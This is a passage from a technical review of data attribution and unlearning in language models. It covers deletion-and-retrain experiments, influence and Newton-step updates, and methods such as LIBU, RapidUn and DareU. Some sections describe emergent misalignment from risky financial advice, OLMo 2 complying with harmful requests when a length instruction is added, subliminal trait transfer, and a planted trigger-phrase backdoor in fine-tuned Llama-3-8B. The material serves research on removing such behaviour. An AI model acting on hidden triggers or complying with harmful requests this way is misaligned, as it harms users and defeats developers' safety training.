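The methods can find bad examples. A separate test used a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless chats. Training on such advice causes "emergent misalignment", in which the model starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove.

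| How the examples were chosen | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |
| By known source | 100% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC, the best method on FTRACE-TREx, barely beats chance here. It removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation comparison did, but the retrained model still gave twice as many misaligned answers. If the difference in misaligned answers isn't noise, some bad examples do much more harm than others, and EK-FAC missed the worst ones.

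Removing traced documents worked in two other 2026 experiments where the cause was a distinct group of bad examples. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2 would sometimes comply with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The behaviour came from a stage of training on 378,341 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In some pairs the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and repeating the stage cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the two answers in those pairs instead cut it by 78%. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that filtering substantially reduced emergent misalignment in each of several narrow fine-tuning sets.

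### Why most behaviours survived

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples, in which case no short list of examples can contain them. Or the checkpoint may already have the behaviours as part of an assistant-like character, and fine-tuning only brings that character out. Any examples of an assistant at work would then have this effect, whatever their subject.

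They lean towards the second explanation and have some evidence for it. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone, or on reasoning problems alone, produced all the behaviours except refusal, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Starting the checkpoint's reasoning with "Okay" also made its answers more like those of the fine-tuned model. Filtering worked somewhat better with a checkpoint from before mid-training, which had seen less assistant-like text.

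This is much the same problem as saturation. In both cases, the fine-tuning data can bring out something the model already had. That doesn't explain everything, though, because by their own tests fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings, and filtering still failed to remove the habit.

Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, supports the other explanation. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, gave a "teacher" model a favourite animal and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal. The researchers ranked the sequences with EK-FAC and other gradient methods, split the ranking into ten equal parts and trained students on each part, with ten seeds. If the ranking were right, students trained on the top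 part would show the strongest preference. Ranking whole sequences worked fairly well on one model, weakly on a second and hardly at all on OLMo 3, except when the animal was a dog. Scoring single tokens was more reliable. The signal seems to sit in a few tokens scattered over many sequences, so deleting whole documents is an imprecise remedy even when it is known which dataset caused the trait.

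Rosser and Lee worked with a small, rough copy of the real process. They trained a limited set of added weights (a method called LoRA) on 1% of the data, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for the official version. A filter could easily look useless on such a model. They also instructed the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference to the user. This may have led it to miss the plain phrase about feelings, although nearly the same instructions worked on the financial advice. Their most surprising result is that the model used bold just as often after they removed the bold markers from the training data. That result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

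### What these tests leave open about pretraining

A fine-tuning test removes documents from only the last and smallest part of a model's training data. If mT5 learned in pretraining that Curie was born in Warsaw, deleting fine-tuning examples won't remove that knowledge, because every retraining starts from the pretrained weights. Removing the documents on the best list left 40% of the facts intact, which may reflect Wikipedia's presence in mT5's pretraining data as much as the quality of the list.

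The data also differ from a web corpus. FTRACE-TREx consists of some 484,000 encyclopedia sentences with labelled facts, while a web collection such as C4 contains unlabelled passages of every kind. Yu and colleagues trained for 60,000 steps with 128 examples per step, which amounts to nearly five passes through the data, whereas training on web text usually takes one or two.

TRAK's scores may be less accurate for pretraining. Park and colleagues cite research suggesting that a network's internal features change quickly early in training, and TRAK's linear approximation doesn't model that phase. Fine-tuning starts from existing features, so it probably suits the approximation better.

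These differences could make deletion more or less effective. Deleting documents before pretraining would also remove the partial knowledge that fine-tuning tests leave in place, so a good list of documents to delete could have a larger effect than it does on FTRACE-TREx. But a web corpus repeats a well-known fact thousands of times, in forms that no annotation covers, so the same list could have almost no effect.

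## Removing documents from pretraining data and retraining

The most direct way to test deletion from pretraining data is to train two models from random starting weights, one on the whole corpus and one without the documents on the removal list. If the second model can still state where Marie Curie was born, it learned this from the rest of the corpus. Each list requires a complete pretraining run, and a fair comparison needs several seeds, so most researchers use small models, which recall few facts even when nothing is deleted.

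Researchers can use less compute than full retraining by replaying one stretch of pretraining from a checkpoint, once with the relevant documents altered and once with them unchanged. They can do this many times with a fairly large model if its developer has published the checkpoints and the exact order of the data. A replay can show that the documents in that stretch helped the model learn a fact at that point, but not that the finished model would lack the fact without them, because the model also trained on other documents before the checkpoint and many more after the stretch.

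### An early test from scratch

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) pretrained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4 and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. For each question, they used software that recognises names to find every C4 document mentioning both the question's main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They sorted the questions into bins by the number of these documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and drew 100 questions from each bin. They then deleted every document matched to the drawn questions and trained a second model on the rest.

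The deletions removed about 30% of C4. Nearly all of the deleted documents must have been linked to questions with more than 10,000 documents each, since the 400 questions in the four lowest bins can account for at most 1.1 million of C4's 365 million documents. Deleting every document that names both entities in a rare fact therefore removes very little data, while doing the same for a hundred famous facts can remove a large part of the corpus.

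On questions that originally had many relevant documents, the retrained model did much worse than the original. On questions with few, the two models did about equally badly, because the original had learned few of the answers. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether deletion works on rare facts that a model has learned.

Kandpal and colleagues trained each model once, for a single pass over its data, so the second model had 30% fewer training steps and was slightly worse overall. They did not train a control model with a random 30% of the data removed, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. Many of the deleted documents were probably irrelevant. In a hand-checked sample of 300 question-document pairs, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

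### Facts that survived a more thorough deletion

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) deleted more of the text about each fact. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on two collections, 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts came from BEAR, a multiple-choice benchmark, and they counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right object first under three different phrasings. For every known fact whose subject and object were mentioned together at least ten times in the corpus, they deleted all sentences that named both. They also deleted sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name had 30,000 or more mentions.

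After retraining, accuracy on the supported facts fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on openly licensed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% for the one trained on Wikipedia. The original Wikipedia model answered about 660 of the 3,221 supported facts correctly, and the retrained model failed on 261 of those, or about 40%. The net drop was much smaller because the retrained model also got about 160 facts right that the original had got wrong.

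Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the multiple-choice format. Deleting the sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to choose "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic, so it may choose "Prague" instead. Chance probably contributed too, since the two models were trained on their data in different orders and there was only one pair of models per collection. The deletion probably caused many of the 261 losses, but it's impossible to tell how many without a control run.

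The other 60% of the known facts survived. Some of the evidence for them probably remained in the corpus, because sentences about France that didn't mention Paris were not deleted and the name matching may have missed unusual forms. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, found a similar result when they removed whole Wikipedia articles and retrained a model with 1 billion weights. Facts repeated in other articles survived, and so did some that had appeared only in a removed article, apparently because the model could infer them.

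### Replaying a stretch of pretraining

Nadkarni and colleagues used the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, an open model family. They replayed 500 training steps of the smaller model and 150 of the larger, each at two points early in pretraining, when the models were learning most of the facts in the test. They targeted facts that a model first got right at the end of the replayed steps and kept getting right up to a much later checkpoint. This gave 62 to 367 facts per test, from 12 relations such as capital city and citizenship.

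They replaced each removed document with an unrelated one from the next stretch of training data, nearly always of exactly the same length, so the altered replay had as many steps as the original. They also ran every condition five times, because even identical replays produced slightly different models when the computation was spread over many GPUs.

They compared accuracy with a majority baseline, which always answers with the most common object for the relation. When they replaced only the documents that named both the subject and the object, 0.5% to 4.7% of the stretch, accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above this baseline. When they replaced every document that named either one, the models did not learn the target facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the loss of text in general did not cause these results.

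Suppressing the 272 facts completely meant removing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents in a stretch, and in the most extreme case more than half of its tokens, which no developer would accept. Still, the result suggests that text naming only the subject or only the object contributes to learning the fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for facts removed from Persian text only. Recall was 30.1% after deleting sentences that named both entities and 24.4% after deleting every sentence with the subject, about the same as the English base model's 24.1%. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and replaces all named entities in the pretraining data with placeholders, which removes knowledge about all of them at once.

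Many questions can't be reduced to a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues also tested three sets of exam-style questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, while OpenBookQA and SciQ cover science. For each question that a model had just learned to answer, they replaced the 1,000 documents ranked highest by either BM25 or dense passage retrieval (DPR). DPR uses a neural network to turn the question and each document into lists of numbers, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, so it can find relevant text that uses different words. The table gives accuracy on the target questions, averaged over three runs.

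| Model and questions | Unaltered replay | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

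BM25 had the larger effect every time, but its lists also replaced 1.6 to 1.8 times as much text as DPR's, because its documents tended to be longer or to overlap less between questions. Volume may not explain the whole difference, since exploratory runs with 2,000 documents per question gave much the same results as runs with 1,000. In a sample of the top-ranked documents, GPT-5 also judged more of BM25's than of DPR's to be relevant. Neither method brought accuracy close to the baseline. The OpenBookQA figures are the least certain because they rest on about 50 questions per model.

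The main caveat is that the replays deleted nothing from the earlier training data. After 2,000 steps on data that included documents about Paris and France, a model may have needed only a little more training to get the capital right. Nadkarni and colleagues name these earlier documents as one possible reason why their deletions only partly worked.

Later training data matter too. In a reverse experiment, they moved documents that named both subject and object from the next stretch into the current one, and the models learned many of the facts a checkpoint early. Presumably, a fact suppressed in one stretch would often come back in the next, as soon as the model trained on documents about it again. To remove the fact from the finished model, a developer has to find those documents in every stretch.

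### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments used gradient scores to choose the documents, and no published study appears to have deleted the documents that a gradient method ranks highest for particular facts and then pretrained a language model from scratch on the rest. Nadkarni and colleagues note that influence functions could supply the lists for their replays, but didn't try it. Sindlinger and colleagues computed influence scores, but only to see whether the scores would identify the sentences they had already deleted.

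Other experiments have some of the necessary parts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced answers back to pretraining documents, but tested the tracing method by fine-tuning. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) includes random-removal controls and several seeds, but every retraining starts from the published GPT-2 weights, which retain what GPT-2 had already learned. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) filtered a code model's training data by influence to improve its coding. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) dropped the 20% of examples with the lowest scores and measured general prediction error, so it did not target anything specific for removal.

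The closest match is a study of grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 67 million weights from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They tested 15 grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences, checking, for instance, whether a model assigns a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself". For each phenomenon, they ranked all the training sentences with EK-FAC and set aside those that contained the phenomenon, which they call direct evidence. They then deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again.

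Each retrained model had the same starting weights and data order as the original it was compared with, and the experiment was repeated with five sets of starting weights. The random control removed sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. A third set of models was retrained without the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. One set of sentence pairs was used to compute the influence scores and a different set to test the retrained models, so a removal list couldn't succeed just by containing text that resembled the test pairs.

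For every phenomenon and all five sets of starting weights, removing the EK-FAC list lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the EK-FAC list also lowered accuracy more than removing BM25's list. Removing a phenomenon's own list lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's list lowered it by only 0.3.

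This is good evidence that gradient scores can find text that matters in pretraining, even when the text doesn't contain the thing tested. The result may not carry over to facts. A model can learn how reflexive pronouns work from thousands of sentences about anybody, but it can learn Curie's birthplace only from text connected with Curie or Warsaw. The largest drops also tended to occur for phenomena the models had barely learned, where a small change to the model is enough to change the answer, whereas a developer would want to remove facts that the model knows well.

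For facts, an influence list would look very different from a list of documents that name both subject and object. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences of their Wikipedia model with K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, only 19% of the top ten sentences for a fact named both entities, while 66% named just one. These could be the sentences that allowed the model to retain facts after the deletions. But many could also be noise, since 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which score highly partly because a single name makes up so much of the text. Finding out would require retraining the model without them.

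### How to run the test

Such a test needs a corpus with passages already labeled by the people and places they are about. *LMEnt* (2025) provides English Wikipedia with 7.3 million annotated mentions, a search index of the training passages, and a set of models trained on them. The annotations include pronouns and other indirect mentions, so a passage that only calls Curie "she" would still be linked to her.

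The researchers should group the facts by how many passages name both subject and object, say 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000, with about 100 facts in each group. They should leave out facts above 10,000, because deleting the documents listed for them would remove so much of the corpus that the retrained model would also differ in ways unrelated to those facts. To avoid choosing facts that a model got right by luck, they could train three reference models with different seeds, keep only the facts that all three get right, and use new seeds for all later runs.

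The experiment should then compare at least these six conditions:

- nothing removed
- random passages removed, matched for length and for how well known their subjects are
- the top passages by EK-FAC with the log-odds loss
- the top passages by BM25
- a merged list, with half its passages from EK-FAC and half from BM25
- every passage that names both subject and object.

The random, EK-FAC, BM25 and merged lists should contain equal amounts of text, and the deletion budget should grow with the number of passages that mention the fact. If 60 passages name both Curie and Warsaw, each list might be tested at 30, 60 and 120 passages, compared with 3,000 or more for a fact mentioned in thousands. Exact copies of a listed passage should also be deleted, or the model will still train on the same text. Other text should replace the deleted passages so that every model trains for the same number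 of steps. Kandpal and colleagues could not match the number of steps because they made a single pass over a smaller corpus.

After training, researchers should test each model by having it complete sentences freely, because on a multiple-choice test an answer can seem better known only because a competing option became less likely. The test prompts should be phrased differently from those used for tracing. Researchers should record the probability of the right answer as well as accuracy, since the probability can show that a fact has weakened even when the model still gets it right. They should also test other facts about the same people, and the same relation for other people, to see what other knowledge the deletion removed.

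With five seeds per condition and three budgets for the lists that vary in length, the experiment requires 70 models, plus the three reference models. Training a model of 1 billion weights on 32 billion tokens, the size that Ghosal and colleagues used, should take about 130 hours on one H100 data-centre GPU (assuming six operations per weight per token and 40% of the chip's peak speed). The whole experiment would need a little under 10,000 GPU-hours, not counting the scoring of passages. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours for their 270 small models, so a well-funded university group could probably afford it.

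The rarest group of facts would be the most informative. If deleting the documents on EK-FAC's list removed these facts from the model and deleting a BM25 list of equal length didn't, tracing would have found documents that a search engine misses. The most frequent facts might remain whichever list was deleted, and a developer would have to consider removing the whole topic. Deleting the merged list would show whether the methods find different parts of the evidence, which the fine-tuning experiments left open.

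## Unlearning updates computed from influence estimates

The influence function offers an alternative to retraining that takes less computation. The formula that ranks documents also estimates how the weights would have differed without some of those documents, so a developer can compute that change and apply it to the finished model. For simple models, the calculation is accurate enough to support a mathematical guarantee. For language models, developers have to simplify it so much that the guarantee no longer holds, and several recent methods use attribution only to guide a different kind of update.

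### The weight change that imitates deletion

Suppose training minimises the total loss L(θ) = Σ ℓᵢ(θ), where θ is the model's weights and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. At the minimum, the gradients gᵢ of the individual examples add up to zero. If the developer removes the forget set F, the remaining gradients add up to minus the sum of the deleted ones, so the old weights no longer minimise the loss on the remaining examples.

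Newton's method estimates where the new minimum lies. It treats the loss around the current weights as a quadratic bowl and jumps to the bottom, which gives

θ_new = θ + H_R⁻¹ · Σ gᵢ, with the sum taken over the examples in F.

The Newton step uses H_R, the Hessian of the loss on the retain set. The influence estimate is the same except that it uses H, the Hessian of the loss on the full training data. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains the advantage of using H, which is that one inverse can be reused for every deletion request, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each forget set.

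The mean of a list of numbers is a model with one weight, so it can show the difference. The mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 is 10, which is the value of θ that minimises Σ ½(θ − xᵢ)². Each number's gradient is θ − xᵢ. At θ = 10 the gradients are 8, 6, 4, 2 and −20, which add up to zero. Each number contributes 1 to the second derivative, so H is 5, and H_R is 4 once the 30 has gone. Deleting the 30 then gives

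- by retraining: (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 5
- by the influence estimate: 10 + (−20) / 5 = 6
- by the Newton step: 10 + (−20) / 4 = 5.

The Newton step is exact because this loss is quadratic. The influence estimate moves the mean too little because it still includes the curvature that the deleted 30 contributed.

The error can grow as the forget set grows. Deleting the 8 as well as the 30 lowers the true mean from 5 to 4 but raises the influence estimate from 6 to 6.4. The estimate adds up the separate effects of the two deletions, both computed at the original mean of 10. The 8 is below that mean, so deleting it raises the estimate. But once the 30 is gone, the true mean is 5, so deleting the 8 lowers it.

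### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned the Newton step into a removal procedure with a guarantee based on the e^ε inequality from differential privacy. With ε = 1, the value in several of their experiments, any outcome is at most about 2.7 times as probable for the updated model as for one retrained without the deleted data, and vice versa, apart from a small allowance δ.

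Their procedure covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input. The loss must be convex, so that training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one, and a penalty on large weights makes the minimum unique. For squared-error losses, the Newton step gives exactly the retrained weights, as it did for the mean. For other losses it gives weights close to them, but even a small error can reveal that the deleted example was in the training data. For example, if every training example has a feature that no other example shares, the weight on that feature is non-zero only if its example was used in training, so a leftover value of 0.0001 proves that it was.

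Guo and colleagues hide the leftover with noise. They add a random term to the loss during the original training, which shifts the final weights by a random amount. To know how much noise is enough, they need a limit on the error, which they measure by the gradient of the retain-set loss at the updated weights. This gradient is zero only at the retrained solution. If the developer deletes m of n examples in one batch, its length is at most

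4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m)),

where C limits the gradient of any single example, γ limits how fast the curvature changes and λ is the strength of the penalty. When n is much larger than m, a batch ten times as large raises the limit about a hundredfold. In practice the procedure computes a much tighter limit from the data, adds it up over successive deletions, and retrains from scratch once the total exceeds what the noise can hide. A later version, which *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) attributes to Sekhari and colleagues, takes the Newton step first and adds the noise to the updated weights.

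A film review classifier took 61.5 seconds to train but only 0.07 seconds to update. On a million photographs of scenes, a model that could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model.

But in both experiments the linear classifier took its inputs from a large pretrained network, and the guarantee covers only the classifier. The film reviews passed through RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on public text. If that text included a biography of Marie Curie, the procedure can't remove its influence. Guo and colleagues suggest training the pretrained network with differential privacy when its data may also need deleting. This limits what the network can learn from any one example and usually lowers accuracy considerably.

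The guarantee depends on convexity, so it doesn't extend to the deep network itself. A convex loss with a penalty has only one minimum, so a small gradient means that the weights are close to the retrained ones. A neural network's loss has many minima, and a retrained network may settle into a different one. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the Newton step can be accurate even if the loss is strongly curved only in the region around the step. However, their result places the updated weights near some local minimum of the retain-set loss, which is guaranteed to be the minimum that retraining would find only if the loss is convex everywhere.

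### Where the estimates break

The penalty in certified removal also ensures that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which keeps H_R⁻¹ from becoming too large. In neural networks, the loss has almost no curvature in many directions. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, measured the curvature of a small image classifier's loss and found it to be zero or nearly zero in a large share of directions. If the gradient along such a direction is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.00001, the Newton step is 1,000 units long and ruins the model.

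The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. A constant of 0.1 shortens that step to about 0.1, but the length then depends almost entirely on the constant rather than the data. Too little damping breaks the model, while too much leaves the forget set's influence in place. Bui and colleagues instead add a penalty on the cube of the distance moved, which sets the damping automatically. For a language model, the curvature itself is an approximation.

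The formula also requires training to have reached a minimum, because its derivation assumes that the gradients add up to zero. Suppose training on the five numbers stops early, at 9. The gradient of the 30 is now −21, and the Newton step gives 9 − 21/4 = 3.75 when the right answer is 5. The developer can correct this by using the gradients of the four remaining numbers instead, which add up to 16 and give 9 − 16/4 = 5. A language model that has seen its pretraining data only once or twice is probably far from a minimum. Making the same correction there requires a pass over the whole retain set, and the step combines deletion with further training.

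Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression with n training examples, d weights and k deletions. For randomly chosen deletions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error of the Newton step grows as kd/n², and the gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate grows as (k^(3/2)·d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)·d^(3/2))/n². With a hundred times as many weights as deletions, the influence estimate is therefore about ten times as far off as the Newton step. For the worst possible choice of deletions, the Newton error grows as (k² + kd)/n², so it rises with the square of k once deletions outnumber weights. Documents on a removal list are chosen for their large effect, so the list is closer to the worst case than to a random choice.

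The proof assumes that d and k are both far below √n. A model with 8 billion weights would need more than 6 × 10¹⁹ training examples to meet this condition. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the pattern to change abruptly outside this range, but the result is only suggestive for language models.

Redundant data may be the worst problem when unlearning facts. Suppose a model has a single weight that chooses between Warsaw and Paris as Curie's birthplace. After training on forty documents that say Warsaw, with a penalty of half the square of the weight, it gives Warsaw a probability of 93%. Retraining without those documents would lower this to 50%, but the influence estimate for deleting all forty lowers it only to 87%. The estimated change is too small because the full-data Hessian still includes the curvature contributed by the deleted documents.

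The Newton step is exact in this example because only the quadratic penalty remains after the deletion. In a language model, the retain set might do little to constrain the answer once the forty documents are deleted, so the step would divide by a curvature close to zero. If the forget set contains only twenty of the forty documents, even retraining leaves Warsaw at 89%.

### Computing the update for a language model

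Without the Hessian, the influence formula reduces to a step along the summed gradients of the forget set. Repeating this step is gradient ascent, a common baseline in language-model unlearning, which raises the loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent doesn't require computing curvature, but unlike the full formula, it doesn't estimate the retrained weights, so it has no target and continues until someone stops it or the model collapses.

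*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) restores an approximation of the curvature. It describes an entry in a public unlearning competition whose organisers had fine-tuned OLMo-7B to memorise invented documents, short biographies with personal details, and real documents from its pretraining data. Competitors received a forget set and a retain set of equal size, and their programs could run for up to an hour.

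Their method, LIBU, has two phases. In the first, it computes the gradient of each weight on batches from the retain set, squares it and averages the squares. The average, F, estimates how much the retained examples depend on that weight. LIBU then changes each weight in proportion to

g_forget / (F + λ),

where g_forget is the average gradient on the forget set and λ is a damping term of 0.001 in the most cautious setting. Weights that matter to the retain set therefore move less. In effect this is a Newton step that ignores all interactions between weights. The printed formula subtracts the quantity, although imitating deletion means adding it, so g_forget is presumably the gradient of a loss with its sign reversed. The protection also depends on the damping, because weights for which F is far below 0.001 all get nearly the same treatment, as in plain gradient ascent.

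The second phase continues training with Sophia, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of curvature and caps the size of each step. In both phases LIBU updates only LoRA weights. Kudelya and Shirnin chose the learning rate and the number of passes by experiment, so the result is no longer an estimate of the weights that retraining would produce.

With the cautious setting, the model still scored 0.483 on MMLU according to the paper's results table (0.469 according to its text), well above the competition's minimum of 0.371. With the most aggressive setting, it scored below the minimum. On a combined measure of forgetting and retention, the cautious setting scored 0.28, compared with zero for gradient ascent and 0.021 for negative preference optimisation (NPO), a similar but more restrained method.

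LIBU's weak point was privacy. The evaluation also included a membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a text was in the training data. Higher scores mean better protection, and LIBU scored 0.0 in every setting, so it failed by the strict definition of unlearning. Kudelya and Shirnin also didn't test the two phases separately, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the influence step contributed.

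More careful treatment of curvature hasn't solved the problem so far. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested SCuReNewton, a later second-order method from the same group as Bui and colleagues' work, on a Llama2-7B model that had learned TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The method had to remove 400 of them. The paper scored answers by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives in the right order. On the questions it was supposed to keep, the updated model scored 0.270, compared with 0.917 after retraining. On Qwen3-8B, the score averaged 0.554 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.369, so the method sometimes preserved the retained knowledge and sometimes destroyed it. Lu is an author of both papers, which makes careless handling of the rival method less likely.

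### Weighting examples and choosing tokens

Attribution can also improve gradient ascent by weighting the examples, without supplying the update. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) starts with a small forget set and a retain set about three times as large, and estimates the influence of every example on every other. A forget example gets a larger weight if it strongly influences the other forget examples, and a smaller one if it influences the retained examples. RapidUn limits the range of the weights, scales them to average one and keeps them fixed. It then raises the weighted loss on the forget set while lowering the weighted loss on the retain set, again with LoRA.

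In the main test, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove a planted behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 instructions, a tenth of which paired a trigger phrase with an irrelevant, science-fiction-style answer. The forget set held about forty of these 799 poisoned examples. The table shows how often a trigger still produced such an answer, along with perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts clean text. Lower is better in every column.

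| Model | Known triggers | New trigger variants | Perplexity on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| Influence within each set only | 16.3% | 10.9% | 44.9 |
| RapidUn, all influences | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retrained without poisoned examples | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

Influence weighting clearly outperformed equal weights, and the advantage held across new forget and retain sets drawn with three seeds. Most of the gain came from influences within each set. Measuring how the two sets affect each other added only about one percentage point.

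Retraining was still much more effective. On a larger dataset, it lowered the response to known triggers by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 29 for RapidUn, though it took about ten hours rather than about eight minutes. A planted trigger is also easier to remove than a fact, because nothing in the clean data could teach the model the same behaviour. Zhao and colleagues do not claim certified deletion or equivalence to retraining.

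*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) applies the same idea to single tokens, updating the model only on those that seem to carry the knowledge. The method, TokenUnlearn, masks the nouns in a question and measures how much the log-probability of each token in the answer changes. For the question "Where was Marie Curie born?", masking her name might lower the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.90 to 0.02, a score of 3.8, and that of "in" from 0.98 to 0.97, a score of 0.01. The final score gives this change a weight of 0.7 and the model's uncertainty at that position a weight of 0.3. The method then unlearns only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores.

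Wu and Zhou added this selection to four existing methods. Adding it to gradient ascent, tested with Llama-2-7B on TOFU, lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.163 to 0.072. Extraction strength measures how readily the model reproduces an answer from its opening words. On the retain set it rose from 0.418 to 0.630, so the model forgot more of the target answers while retaining more of the others. This fits the dilution that Yu and colleagues found in tracing.

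Gains were smaller on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Qwen3-8B answered 75.9% of the biosecurity questions correctly before unlearning. NPO lowered this to 42.6% without token selection and 40.8% with it. Token selection mainly reduced the damage to other knowledge, raising accuracy on MMLU from 57.1% to 61.6%.

This "token-level attribution" identifies which words in a given text depend on the question. It doesn't trace anything to training documents, so a developer still needs another way to find the text. RapidUn has the same limitation, since it ranks examples only within sets that someone has already chosen.

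### Making attribution the objective

Lu and colleagues train the model to lower the attribution score itself. They argue that the loss on the forget set is a poor target. A model retrained without the forget set still assigns fairly high probability to some of the deleted answers and very low probability to others, so no single loss value is right for all of them, and pushing the loss as high as possible rewards nonsense. One collapsed model answered a question by repeating the word "keen". The attribution score, by contrast, should be close to zero for every answer if the forget set has no influence.

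DareU, a method by Lu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to make a model's answers less traceable to the data owner who wants deletion. An influence function could in principle score each answer, but Lu and colleagues rule it out because DareU needs new scores repeatedly during training. They instead use a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise which data owner's collection a text resembles. The main model answers questions from the forget set, the classifier estimates the probability that each answer came from the owner who wants deletion, and lower probabilities earn higher rewards. A second term keeps the main model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

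DareU was tested on TOFU and on 8,000 scientific abstracts from 20 subject categories, one of which the model had to forget. The table gives ROUGE-L recall for Llama2-7B. The target in each column is the retrained model's score.

| Model | TOFU, forget set | TOFU, retain set | Abstracts, forget set | Abstracts, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.825 | 0.895 |
| Retrained | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.172 | 0.908 |
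| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.283 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.456 | 0.704 |

DareU comes close to the retrained model on TOFU's forget set and keeps most of the other answers, but on the abstracts it removes only about half as much as retraining does. It took 39% of the time to repeat the fine-tuning on TOFU and 20% on the abstracts, a modest saving compared with that of certified removal.

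The classifier detects resemblance, not influence. When one publisher withdraws a biography of Curie, the model can still output "Warsaw" and get a high reward, as long as the sentence looks more like another publisher's text.

The model may also learn to lower attribution scores mainly on the classifier used for training. On that classifier, the average score fell from 0.738 to 0.324. When Lu and colleagues scored DareU with an independent method based on invisible watermarks in the training text, the average fell only from 0.854 to 0.703.

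## Unlearning updates computed from datamodel predictions

An influence estimate predicts how a model's weights would differ if some documents had been left out of its training data. A datamodel instead directly predicts what the retrained model would output for a particular question. A developer can then fine-tune the existing model until it gives the predicted outputs. This works well on small image classifiers, but nobody appears to have published a test on a language model.

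### Fitting a datamodel

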